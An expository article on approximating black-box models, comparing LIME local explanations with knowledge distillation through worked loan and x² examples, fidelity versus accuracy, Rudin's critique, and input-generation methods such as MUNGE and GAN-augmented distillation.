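# Local explanations and model distillation as ways of approximating a black-box model

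## What local explanations and distillation have in common

Local explanation and model distillation are two ways of approximating a trained machine-learning model with a simpler one. Both involve running inputs through the trained model and fitting the simpler model to the outputs. The best-known local method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), explains a single prediction by fitting a small model, usually a linear one, around the input that produced it. Model distillation trains one simpler model to imitate the original over its whole range of inputs, so that people can either interpret the simpler model or run it in place of the original.

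### Black boxes, teachers and students

A black box is a trained model whose outputs a user can request for any input but whose workings the user does not read. Sometimes the workings are secret, but often they are open to inspection and too hard to interpret. For example, anyone with the file can print out a forest of 500 decision trees, but they can't tell from the printout why the forest rejected a particular loan applicant. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) describes such models as mapping inputs directly to predictions without giving any information about how the decision was made.

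In their basic form, both methods need only query access, which means being able to choose an input and get the black box's output. Researchers call such methods model-agnostic because they do not depend on the type of model being approximated, and post hoc because they are applied after that model has been trained. One practical benefit, noted in the textbook chapter *LIME*, is that a team can replace a support vector machine with a better-performing set of boosted trees and still explain predictions with the same kind of simple model.

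One reason to approximate a model with a second one is doubt about whether the first one works. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. LIME's explanations pointed to the cause, which the held-out accuracy had not revealed. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

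The other reason is to save storage and computing power. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) observed in *Model compression* that the best-performing models were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, which take up too much storage for a handheld organiser and need more computing power than a hearing aid can supply.

The same terms can describe both methods. The teacher is the black box. The student, which papers on explanation often call a surrogate, is the simpler model fitted to the teacher's outputs. The pseudo-sample is the set of generated inputs together with the teacher's outputs on them, and the sampling distribution is the probability distribution from which the inputs are drawn. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. It differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth. A student that matches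 its teacher on every input, including those the teacher gets wrong, has perfect fidelity.

### The loop, run twice on one loan model

Both methods go through the same four steps:

1. Choose inputs, usually by drawing them at random from a sampling distribution.
2. Ask the teacher for its output on each.
3. Fit a student to the resulting pseudo-sample.
4. Use the student, as an explanation or as a replacement.

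The steps can turn out very differently, as this invented loan model, simple enough to check by hand, illustrates. The model takes an applicant's yearly income and existing debt and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. For incomes of $60,000 or more, it returns 0.90 regardless of debt. For incomes below $60,000, it returns 0.80 minus 0.02 for every $1,000 of debt. The bank lends if the probability is 0.50 or above. The analyst knows none of these rules and can only query the model.

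Consider an applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $20,000. The model returns 0.40 and the bank refuses. To explain the refusal with LIME, the analyst draws inputs around this applicant, queries the teacher on each, and gives each one a weight that shrinks with its distance from the applicant. The weight in this example is exp(−D²/100), where D is the distance in thousands of dollars. Five draws might come out like this:

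| Income | Debt | Teacher's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42,000 | $16,000 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| $37,000 | $24,000 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| $45,000 | $21,000 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| $38,000 | $18,000 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| $75,000 | $22,000 | 0.90 | 0.000005 |

A real run uses far more inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues drew 5,000 when they timed LIME on a random forest of 1,000 trees, and an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop.

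The student is a linear formula, and the analyst picks the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error. The fifth draw has almost no weight. The other four lie exactly on one plane, so the fit gives 0.80 minus 0.02 per $1,000 of debt, and the income coefficient is zero to four decimal places. The analyst can now truthfully tell the applicant that debt was the reason for the refusal and that paying off $5,000 would raise the probability to 0.50. But the explanation leaves out that a rise in income to $60,000 would also have secured the loan. At that income and the same debt, the student still predicts 0.40, whereas the teacher returns 0.90.

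To distil the same model into a decision tree, the analyst draws inputs from the bank's full range of applicants, say incomes from $20,000 to $100,000 and debts from nothing to $40,000, with every combination equally likely. The analyst records the model's decision, lend or refuse, for each input and fits a short tree to those decisions. The best first split is at an income of about $60,000. A tree with only that split, which lends above the line and refuses below it, agrees with the model on 81% of inputs. These are all the inputs in the upper half of the income range and the five-eighths of those in the lower half where debts exceed $15,000. A second split, at a debt of about $15,000 on the low-income branch, removes nearly all the remaining disagreement.

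The tree puts income first, while LIME's student gives it no weight. Neither is wrong, because features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa, as Ribeiro and colleagues note. The tree suits an auditor who wants to know the bank's lending policy. It is less useful to the applicant, because fitting a tree to decisions discards the difference between a probability of 0.48 and one of 0.20.

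The tree in this example is an interpretive student, meant for people to read. If the bank had only wanted cheaper software, the analyst could have fitted a small neural network to the teacher's outputs on the same inputs. That network would be a compression student, meant to run in the teacher's place, and nobody would need to understand it.

### Where the two methods came from

The interpretive kind of distillation came first. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. The network acts as an "oracle" that labels the original training examples and as many generated ones as the algorithm needs. The generated examples help lower down in the tree, where an ordinary tree-growing algorithm has too little data to choose good splits.

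Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classified the same way. It ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% on four data sets (votes in the US Congress, heart disease and two DNA problems). The extracted trees were also more accurate than trees grown directly from the training data by C4.5, a standard algorithm of the time. On heart disease, the extracted trees were 81.8% accurate and the C4.5 trees 71.0%. The gap was smaller on the other three data sets. TREPAN made no assumptions about the network's architecture or training, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it could also extract trees from other opaque systems, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

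Others used the same procedure to reduce the computation a model needs. Zeng and Martinez (2000), in *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers*, drew a "pseudo training set" based on the distribution of the original data, labelled it by querying an ensemble, and trained a single neural network on the result. In *Model compression* (2006), Buciluǎ and colleagues reported compressing large ensembles into smaller, faster models, usually without significant loss in performance. *Model compression* cites both Craven and Shavlik's trees and Zeng and Martinez's network, so the readable students and the smaller, faster ones have common origins.

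Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) later introduced the name "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, for their own version of a strategy they credited to Caruana's group. One of their experiments shows why it can help to train a small model on a large model's outputs as well as on the original data. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's output probabilities. Those probabilities contain more information than the correct answer, such as that one particular 2 looks a little like a 3 and another a little like a 7. The small network that made 146 errors was trained without regularisation (measures against overfitting), so some other remedy might also have closed part of the gap.

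Terminology in this area has never been consistent. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, lists "model compression", "compact approximations", "mimicking models" and "teacher-student models" as names for closely related ideas, and uses "knowledge distillation" for any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. Developers of large language models now use "distillation" to mean training a smaller model on text generated by a larger one.

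Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 in response to the global approach. They counted Craven and Shavlik among those who learn a potentially interpretable model from another model's predictions, and objected that an approximation of the whole model has trouble staying faithful near any one input. They argued that it is much more feasible to approximate the model only in the neighbourhood of that input.

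"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also tested whether people could use the explanations. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow or background as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow or background and 3 trusted the classifier. The sample is small and the researchers planted the flaw, but people hope to find flaws of this kind with LIME.

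### The remark that links them

In *S-LIME*, which proposes a stabilised version of LIME, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) write that post hoc explanation resembles knowledge distillation because both train a new model on an original model's predictions, usually for synthetic examples. LIME's new model applies only close to one point, while distillation compresses the original model globally. LIME is used to produce an interpretable model, whereas distillation is generally used to improve computational and predictive performance.

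Zhou and colleagues added a prediction. LIME is known to be unstable, and one might expect distillation methods to show the same instability.

Stability here means how consistently repeating the procedure gives the same student. They were concerned with the case where the teacher and the instance being explained stay fixed and only the random inputs change between runs. The resulting variation in the student is Monte Carlo variability. They compared the students' structure, which is the part people read. For LIME, this is the selected features and their order, and for a tree, it is the splits. Retraining the teacher on other data or with another random seed can also change the student. This is teacher variability, and extra querying will not remove it.

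The prediction about distillation is only an expectation, which Zhou and colleagues support by citing one earlier work that documented instability in decision trees used as global explanations. Those trees are interpretive students, which share LIME's purpose. TREPAN's tree and LIME's linear formula are both meant to be read, and differ only in how much of the teacher they cover. A compression student differs from LIME in both purpose and coverage, so evidence about unstable trees does not settle whether instability matters for a small network that nobody reads.

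### Where the comparison stops

Some local explanations involve no student. A basic saliency map, for example, uses the network's derivatives to show how strongly a small change in each pixel of an image would change the output. It uses no pseudo-sample, so it has no Monte Carlo variability, although such maps have other problems. A gradient-based method can still use a student. One method that Ribeiro and colleagues compared with LIME first fits a smooth approximation to the whole classifier, then takes the gradient of that approximation at the input of interest. The four steps describe this method well enough.

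Distillation often uses more than the teacher's outputs on synthetic inputs. Hinton and colleagues found that the original training data worked well as the set of inputs, especially if the student also learned to predict the true labels, which had a relative weight of 0.5 in the training objective of their speech-recognition experiment. They observed that a small student cannot match its teacher exactly, and that it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer. Using true labels is therefore sensible when the goal is compression, but questionable when the student is meant to explain the teacher, because the labels pull the student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong, and an auditor most wants to see those errors.

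Other versions of distillation train the student to reproduce the activity of selected hidden neurons in the teacher, which requires more than query access. Distillation is most like LIME when the student learns only from the teacher's answers to generated inputs, but even then the similarity is limited to outputs. Mumuni and Mumuni caution that a post hoc explanation may not reflect how the model actually made a prediction, and a student that matches all of its teacher's answers may still compute them differently.

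## Deciding where the student must be accurate and what it is for

In the loan example, the analyst who moved from LIME's formula to the distilled tree changed both the range of applicants on which the student had to match the teacher and what people would use the student for. A single formula covers both methods and makes these decisions explicit.

### One objective for both methods

Write f for the teacher, g for the student and z for a generated input. Both methods look for the student that minimises

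E[ w(z) × loss(f(z), g(z)) ] + penalty(g)

E is the expected value, or average, over z drawn from the sampling distribution. The loss measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the weight w(z) sets how much a mismatch at z counts. The penalty is larger for more complex students. The analyst must also choose a class of students to search, such as straight lines or short trees.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote LIME's objective in almost this form and left the parts open, so that others could plug in different losses, students and penalties. In their own experiments the penalty was zero for a linear formula with at most K features and infinite for a longer one. Papers on distillation seldom write out every part, but their choices fit the same formula:

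| Part | LIME | Interpretive student (TREPAN's tree) | Compression student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling distribution | Variations on one input, or draws from the whole data range | Training inputs, plus generated ones that follow each feature's distribution | Training inputs, unlabelled data or generated inputs |
| Weight w | Shrinks with distance from the input | 1 for every input | Usually 1 for every input |
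| Loss | Squared difference between outputs | Disagreement about the class | Mismatch between output probabilities, or between the raw scores behind them |
| Student class | Linear formulas | Decision trees | Smaller neural networks |
| Penalty | At most K features | At most 15 internal nodes | None, since the analyst fixes the network's size beforehand |

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN reduces the quantity in the formula one node at a time. At each step it expands the node with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the fraction of inputs that arrive at the node. This product is the node's share of the average disagreement between the tree and the network.

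The choices in the first two rows of the table can substitute for each other. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, use this fact to fit LIME into a general account of explanation methods. An average over inputs from a narrow distribution equals a weighted average over inputs from a broad one if each weight is the ratio of the narrow distribution's probability density to the broad one's. An analyst can therefore make a student local by drawing inputs close to the case, or by drawing them widely and giving the distant ones little weight. The equivalence holds for unlimited inputs, but with a few thousand, drawing widely uses many queries on inputs that get little weight, like the applicant with an income of $75,000 in the loan example.

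### Three students of one curve

A simple example shows how much depends on the sampling distribution. Let the teacher be f(x) = x² and the student a straight line, with squared error as the loss and a weight of 1 everywhere. R² measures fidelity as the share of the variance in the teacher's outputs that the student accounts for, so a perfect student scores 1 and the best constant scores 0. The figures assume unlimited inputs, so they contain no sampling error.

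Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The best-fitting line is flat, at a height of 1/3, because the curve's fall on the left cancels its rise on the right. The line's slope and R² are both 0. Anyone who took the slope as an explanation would conclude that x has no effect, even though x alone determines the output.

Now suppose the inputs come from a normal distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best line is x − 0.24, with an R² of 0.98 (it accounts for 0.0100 of the 0.0102 variance in the teacher's outputs). Its slope of 1 matches the curve's slope at 0.5. The slopes match because, as Han and colleagues prove, the least-squares line for normally distributed inputs has the teacher's average slope over those inputs. The slope of x² is 2x, which averages 1 when x averages 0.5.

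A global student can do much better than the flat line if the analyst allows it two pieces, one on each side of zero. Over uniform inputs from −1 to 1, the best pair is x − 1/6 on the right and −x − 1/6 on the left, with an R² of 15/16, or about 0.94. In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) study students of this kind, decision trees with a linear formula in each leaf, and also measure fidelity by R². They see such trees as a compromise between one simple formula, which rarely fits a complex teacher everywhere, and local students, a great many of which would have to be fitted and read to understand the teacher.

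The two-line student has a good R², but its slope is 1 everywhere to the right of zero, and the true slope at x = 0.1 is 0.2. Someone using it to find how the output responds to x at that point would get an answer five times too large. A single line fitted to normal inputs around 0.1, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, has the correct slope of 0.2 but an R² of only 0.67. The single line gives the better explanation at that point despite its lower score. The two scores are not comparable because they measure fidelity on different sets of inputs.

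### How local is local?

The standard deviation of 0.1 was arbitrary, and every LIME user has to make a similar choice. The kernel width, σ in LIME's distance weight exp(−D²/σ²), usually sets the size of the neighbourhood.

If the analyst widens the kernel in the loan example from $10,000 to $40,000 and keeps the same five draws, the weight of the $75,000 applicant rises from 0.000005 to 0.46. In the new formula, each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.014 to the probability of repayment and each extra $1,000 of debt subtracts 0.015. The applicant receiving the explanation would now hear that income and debt matter about equally, instead of hearing that only debt matters. The formula from the narrow kernel describes how the bank's model treats people with incomes below $60,000, while the formula from the wide kernel mixes that with the jump at $60,000.

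The same thing happens with the curve. When inputs are uniform from −1 to 1 and weighted by their distance from 0.5, the line has a slope of 1 with a kernel width of 0.1 and 0.46 with a width of 0.75, and it flattens towards 0 as the kernel widens further.

There is no general rule for choosing the right width. In the textbook chapter *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, Gruber and Kopper note that nobody can say in advance how to specify a neighbourhood properly, and that an explanation that depends heavily on such settings can hardly be trusted. LIME's software sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features by default, so users don't have to choose one.

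The choice of where to centre the neighbourhood is also debatable. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) examined the version of LIME in its software library, which draws inputs from a normal distribution matched to the whole data set and relies on the weights for locality. They trained a random forest on two interlocking crescents of points, then plotted the class boundary implied by LIME's student at each of three points. The three boundaries had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near each point. They attributed this to globally influential features hiding the ones that mattered locally.

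Their alternative searches outwards from the input until it finds a nearby input that the teacher classifies differently. It then draws inputs uniformly from a ball around that second input, where both classes are likely to occur, and fits a linear student to the teacher's classifications. Laugel and colleagues compared this method with LIME on the crescents and on four real data sets. They scored each student on how well it separated the forest's two classes close to the original input, using the AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

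| Data set | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width was nearly enough on the crescents but did little on the real data. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the score measures only how well a student separates the classes, which a student fitted at the boundary is designed to do. The score does not measure how well a student tracks the teacher's probabilities. All the teachers were random forests.

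Whether to sample around the input or around the boundary depends on whether the person wants to understand the score or the decision. Suppose a second loan applicant has an income of $55,000 and debts of $35,000. The model returns 0.10 and the bank refuses the loan. For small changes to this application, only debt affects the probability, so a student fitted tightly around the applicant would explain the score in terms of debt. But the applicant would be approved with $5,000 more income, whereas they would have to pay off $20,000 of debt to be approved that way. A student fitted around the nearest boundary would therefore explain the refusal in terms of income.

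### Why no student is right everywhere

Han and colleagues argue that choices of this kind account for much of the disagreement between explanation methods. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, approximate the teacher with a linear function over some neighbourhood, but differ in the neighbourhood and the loss they use. SmoothGrad averages the teacher's gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is equivalent to fitting a linear function whose slope best matches the teacher's slopes at those copies. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the result becomes the plain gradient used in a basic saliency map. The map's values are therefore those of a linear student with a vanishingly small neighbourhood, even though making the map doesn't involve fitting a student.

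From this account they derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Each student in the chosen class has a largest loss over all inputs, and d is the smallest of these largest losses. If no student in the class can reproduce the teacher, d is above zero. Every student therefore has a loss of at least d at some input, however accurate it is in its own neighbourhood. A second neighbourhood that stretches from the explained input to that bad one will contain a loss of at least d.

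If the teacher is the curve x² between −1 and 1, the straight line with the smallest worst-case error is the horizontal line at 0.5. It is off by 0.5 at −1, 0 and 1, so d is 0.25 in squared error. The local line x − 0.24 stays within 0.01 of the teacher between 0.4 and 0.6. At x = −1, however, it predicts −1.24 while the teacher returns 1, a squared error of about 5.

The argument also applies to a single global student, because the proof does not depend on the width of the first neighbourhood. No two-line student of the curve can keep its error below 1/8 everywhere, and the one with an R² of 0.94 is off by 1/6 at zero and at both ends. Similarly, a distilled tree with high average fidelity can approximate the model poorly for a particular applicant.

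Global students can still be useful despite the theorem. It concerns the largest loss, which a single bad input can produce, and does not measure how common bad inputs are. The bound also falls as the class of students grows. With twenty lines instead of two, the smallest possible worst-case error on the curve drops from 0.125 to 0.00125, though few people would want to read twenty formulas. If the teacher belongs to the student's class, d is zero.

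A student may also do well on kinds of input it never saw in training. Hinton and colleagues distilled their digit-recognition network without showing the student a single 3. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias term for "3" was badly set. After the researchers corrected that term, it missed only 14. They chose the correction that gave the best results on the test set, so that figure is optimistic, but the student had evidently learned a good deal about threes from the network's probabilities for images of other digits.

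When the teacher does belong to the student's class, Han and colleagues expect an explanation method to recover it exactly. The version of LIME they analyse, which switches features on and off, does not do this on continuous data. It returns each coefficient of a linear teacher multiplied by the feature's value. For the first loan applicant, who owes $20,000, the coefficient for debt would be −0.40 instead of −0.02 per $1,000. That is the correct effect of having the debt at all, but it would mislead anybody who took it as the effect of borrowing a little more.

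In their experiments, the choice of test inputs largely determined which method did best, so comparing methods on only one kind of input can mislead. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on life-expectancy data, then changed the features that each method had ranked as unimportant and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME was among the best methods when they set those features to zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added random noise instead.

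### Explaining the teacher and replacing it

A student used to explain the teacher has to match its predictions, including the mistakes, while a student used to replace the teacher has to do the teacher's job, and matching is only a means to that end. Craven and Shavlik reported both accuracy and agreement with the network for their trees. On one of the DNA problems, the tree classified 87.6% of the test examples correctly, so replacing the network with it would lose three percentage points of accuracy. The tree matched the network's predictions on only 85.7% of the examples, which makes it wrong as an explanation for about one decision in seven.

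When a student is meant to replace its teacher, mismatches between them can even be an advantage. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled an image-recognition network into a student with the same design, which could therefore have matched it perfectly. The student did not match it, and when it learned from a small set of images, it was more accurate than its teacher. As they point out, a student can outperform its teacher only by differing from it. When they added generated images to the distillation data, the student's fidelity rose and its accuracy fell. With a stronger teacher, an ensemble of three such networks, both rose, though accuracy rose only slightly.

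Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar separation between performance and agreement with the teacher in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the average performance of the smaller models by up to 10%. On mathematical problems, however, there was no statistically significant correlation between how well a student performed and how often it gave the same answer as its teacher. Accurate students did not reliably reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps either, but the researchers measured this by overlap in wording, which is a crude test because two sound derivations can share few words.

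A company that wants a cheaper model needs the student to do the task well, but it hardly matters whether the student makes the same mistakes as its teacher. Hinton and colleagues distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one, which classified 60.8% of short audio segments correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for a single network trained in the usual way. Its word error rate matched that of the ten.

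The student's purpose also affects which inputs it must be accurate on and how its size is penalized. A student that replaces the black box needs to be accurate on the inputs it will receive in use. Liu (2018) describes fresh, unlabelled data from the training distribution as ideal for training such a student, though often none is left over. An auditor may care more about accuracy on rare applicants, or on invented pairs of applicants who differ in only one respect. Limiting a tree to 15 nodes makes it easier to read, whereas limiting the size of a network saves memory and computing time.

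### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to using students as explanations at all. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. If a student agrees with its teacher 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which ones are wrong can trust neither the student nor the teacher.

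Rudin also argues that even a student that reproduces the teacher's predictions can use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that the program depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with other features. She would rather call such students "summaries of predictions".

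The best reply draws on work that does not address her directly. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model, so they asked for faithfulness near the input instead. Han and colleagues describe an explanation as a simplification that is accurate enough to be useful, meaning that it predicts the teacher's outputs for a stated set of inputs. On this view, an error outside that set does not count against the explanation. LIME's formula for the first loan applicant is wrong at an income of $60,000, but it gives the exact effect of paying off debt, up to the full amount owed.

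An analyst with query access to the teacher can also check whether a student's prediction is wrong in a given case by comparing it with the teacher's output. This only partly answers Rudin's point about the 10%, because a student can match the teacher's output at an input and still misrepresent how the teacher behaves around it. For example, the two-line student of x² matches its teacher at x ≈ 0.211, but its slope there is 1, while the teacher's is 0.42. To detect this, the analyst would also have to compare outputs at several nearby inputs.

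The person who receives the explanation usually can't run such checks. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that local explanations provide no tangible information about a complex decision function without an assurance that the function is simple or that the explanation remains stable nearby. A refused applicant told only "your debt was too high" can't tell whether that would still be true after repaying $5,000 or would stop being true after repaying $500. The reply to Rudin therefore works only if the explanation comes with the region it covers and its measured fidelity there. Ribeiro and colleagues did suggest showing users an estimate of faithfulness.

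The reply does not address her argument about features. She recommends using an interpretable model from the start, and reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Another way to end up with an interpretable model is to distill the black box and deploy the readable student in place of the teacher. On Craven and Shavlik's four data sets, this would have reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

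## Generating the inputs and asking the teacher

Once the analyst has decided where the student must be accurate, they need inputs from that region. LIME generates them with a method that depends on whether the case is a text, an image or a table row. Distillation has more options, some of which don't require generated inputs.

### Deleting words and greying out patches

For a text, LIME deletes words at random. The student receives a list with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word deleted. The textbook chapter *LIME* applies this to a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a classifier rates as 99% likely to be spam. Of the chapter's five altered versions, the two that keep "channel!" score 0.99 and the three without it score 0.17. The student's prediction therefore depends only on that word. Each version is weighted by the proportion of words it keeps,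 so one with a single word missing has a weight of 6/7, or 0.86.

A seven-word comment has only 128 versions (2⁷), few enough for an analyst to query the classifier on all of them. A 30-word text has over a billion, so the analyst has to sample.

Changing single pixels of an image would rarely affect the prediction, so LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, and replaces some of them with a plain colour such as grey. By default, the LIME software library queries the teacher on 1,000 versions of each image. An implementation from DEEL, a research project on dependable AI, uses 150.

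Every input made this way is the original with parts removed, so the sampling itself keeps the explanation close to the case being explained. It also limits what the explanation can reveal. For example, deleting words from a harmless comment can't show that adding "subscribe" would have turned it into spam.

### Where LIME centres its draws for a table

When LIME explains a loan refusal, by default it draws inputs centred on the averages of the training data, as in the version that Laugel and colleagues tested, and only the distance weights make the explanation local. The library's documentation lists centring the draws on the applicant's own figures as an option that the analyst must turn on. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020), however, describes LIME as drawing from a normal distribution around the instance.

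By default, the library also divides each numeric feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the algorithm then picks one of the four bins for each feature with equal probability and draws a number from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. It draws each feature independently, and the instance has no influence on the draws. For each feature, the student receives only whether the drawn value falls in the same bin as the instance's value.

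This can reverse an explanation. Suppose the bank's training data are spread evenly over incomes from $20,000 to $100,000 and debts from nothing to $40,000. The first loan applicant, with an income of $40,000 and debts of $20,000, falls in the lowest income bin and in the debt bin from $10,000 to $20,000. With unlimited draws spread evenly within each bin, the averages are:

| Feature | Teacher's average inside the applicant's bin | Average outside it | Student's coefficient |
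|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.73 | −0.33 |
| Debt | 0.70 | 0.63 | +0.07 |

At their default width, the distance weights change either coefficient by less than 0.02. The applicant would hear that a low income counted against them and that their debt helped slightly. With draws close to the applicant, LIME's explanation was instead that only debt mattered and that it counted against them. Both explanations are correct, but they describe different comparisons. The default draws compare the applicant with the bank's other applicants, many of whom owe more, while the close draws show what would happen if this applicant borrowed or repaid a little.

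The textbook chapter calls sampling from the centre of the data problematic, but notes the advantage that some draws are likely to get a different prediction from the instance's, which gives LIME a difference to explain. If the draws were all close to a confidently classified case, the teacher might return nearly the same output for each one.

An analyst who wants centred draws also has to turn off binning, because centring applies only to continuous features. Even then, the draws are spread as widely as the training data. In the loan example, the standard deviation of income is about $23,000. If the draws are centred on an income of $40,000, about 19% of them would be above $60,000, where the model follows a different rule, and about 4% would be negative.

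### MUNGE and other ways to invent rows

For distillation, the generated rows should cover the whole range of the data and still look like real ones. Buciluǎ and colleagues devised an algorithm called MUNGE for their compression work. Bodensteiner (2020), in *Knowledge distillation*, a master's thesis, describes its steps:

1. Put the numeric features on a common scale and find each row's nearest neighbour.
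2. Make a copy of the data.
3. Go through the copy row by row. For each feature, with a chosen probability, swap the row's value with its neighbour's. Categorical values swap exactly. For a numeric feature, draw the row's new value from a normal distribution centred on the neighbour's value, and the neighbour's new value from one centred on the row's.
4. Store the altered copy, return to the original data and repeat until there are enough rows.

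The teacher then labels the result. The standard deviation in step 3 is the gap between the two values divided by a constant the analyst chooses. If two neighbouring applicants earn $40,000 and $44,000 and the constant is 2, the first applicant's new income is drawn around $44,000 and the second applicant's around $40,000, both with a standard deviation of $2,000. The blog post *Model Compression and MUNGE*, which includes an implementation, warns that the output is very sensitive to both the swapping probability and this constant.

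Swapping values between rows is an old technique in official statistics. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) explains that it preserves the distribution of each feature exactly but can create impossible combinations. MUNGE reduces this risk by swapping only between neighbours, since two similar people can usually exchange incomes without either becoming implausible. According to Bodensteiner, students trained on MUNGE's rows in the 2006 experiments outperformed those trained on random points from a box around the data. In his own tests, networks distilled with a modified MUNGE made fewer errors on all 19 data sets than networks fitted directly to the data. On 17 of the sets, the distilled networks' error rate was either below the teacher's or less than one percentage point above it.

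Kernel density sampling is simpler. The analyst picks a real row at random, adds a little normally distributed noise to each number, and repeats. This draws from a smoothed version of the data. If the noise is small, features that rise and fall together in the real rows still do so in the new ones. Noise makes no sense for a yes-or-no feature, so the analyst can instead flip each one with a small probability. If a row has ten such features and each flips with a probability of 5%, about 60% of the generated rows keep all ten unchanged. Independent flips can still produce contradictions, such as an applicant who is both retired and employed full-time.

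Analysts can also train a model to generate the rows. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, derive a bound that shows what the generator contributes. If no single loss exceeds 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

disagreement on real inputs ≤ disagreement on generated inputs + √((V − log δ)/m) + distance between the two distributions

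Here V is a constant that depends on the complexity of the student class, and m is the number of generated inputs. Generating 100 times as many inputs reduces the square-root term to a tenth of its size but does not reduce the distance term. The bound is more a guide than a guarantee, because the distance can be as large as 2 and a bound of 1 or more is uninformative.

Fakoor and colleagues point out that modelling the full distribution of a table is at least as hard as the prediction problem the teacher solved. They instead train a network on the easier task of predicting each feature from all the others. Starting from a real row, they use Gibbs sampling, replacing the features one at a time with draws from these predictions. After one round the row still resembles a real one. More rounds give more variety, but if the predictions are poor, the rows become less like the real data. Across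 30 data sets, the single models they distilled were more accurate than ensembles built by the automated tools H2O and auto-sklearn, and over ten times faster. The distilled models almost matched their own teacher, which was a stronger ensemble.

### Distilling on real data

LIME trains on synthetic examples, but many distilled students are trained without any. Hinton and colleagues call the inputs used for distillation the transfer set, which they say can be either unlabelled data or the teacher's original training set. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018) write in *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* that researchers who follow Buciluǎ and colleagues generate new inputs when they have no fresh data, while those who follow Hinton and colleagues usually reuse the training set.

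Liu and colleagues argue that reusing the teacher's training data is second best, because the teacher's answers on that data are often unrepresentative. The teachers in their image experiments classified every training image correctly but made errors on new ones. A student trained only on the teacher's training images also gets no information about how the teacher behaves on other inputs. The researchers therefore added images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce inputs that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

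| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student without distillation | Distilled on training images | Distilled on training and generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN and LeNet | 78.1 | 66.2 | 71.0 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-18 and a 5-layer network | 94.2 | 78.8 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| WideResNet and ResNet-18 | 95.8 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 95.0 |

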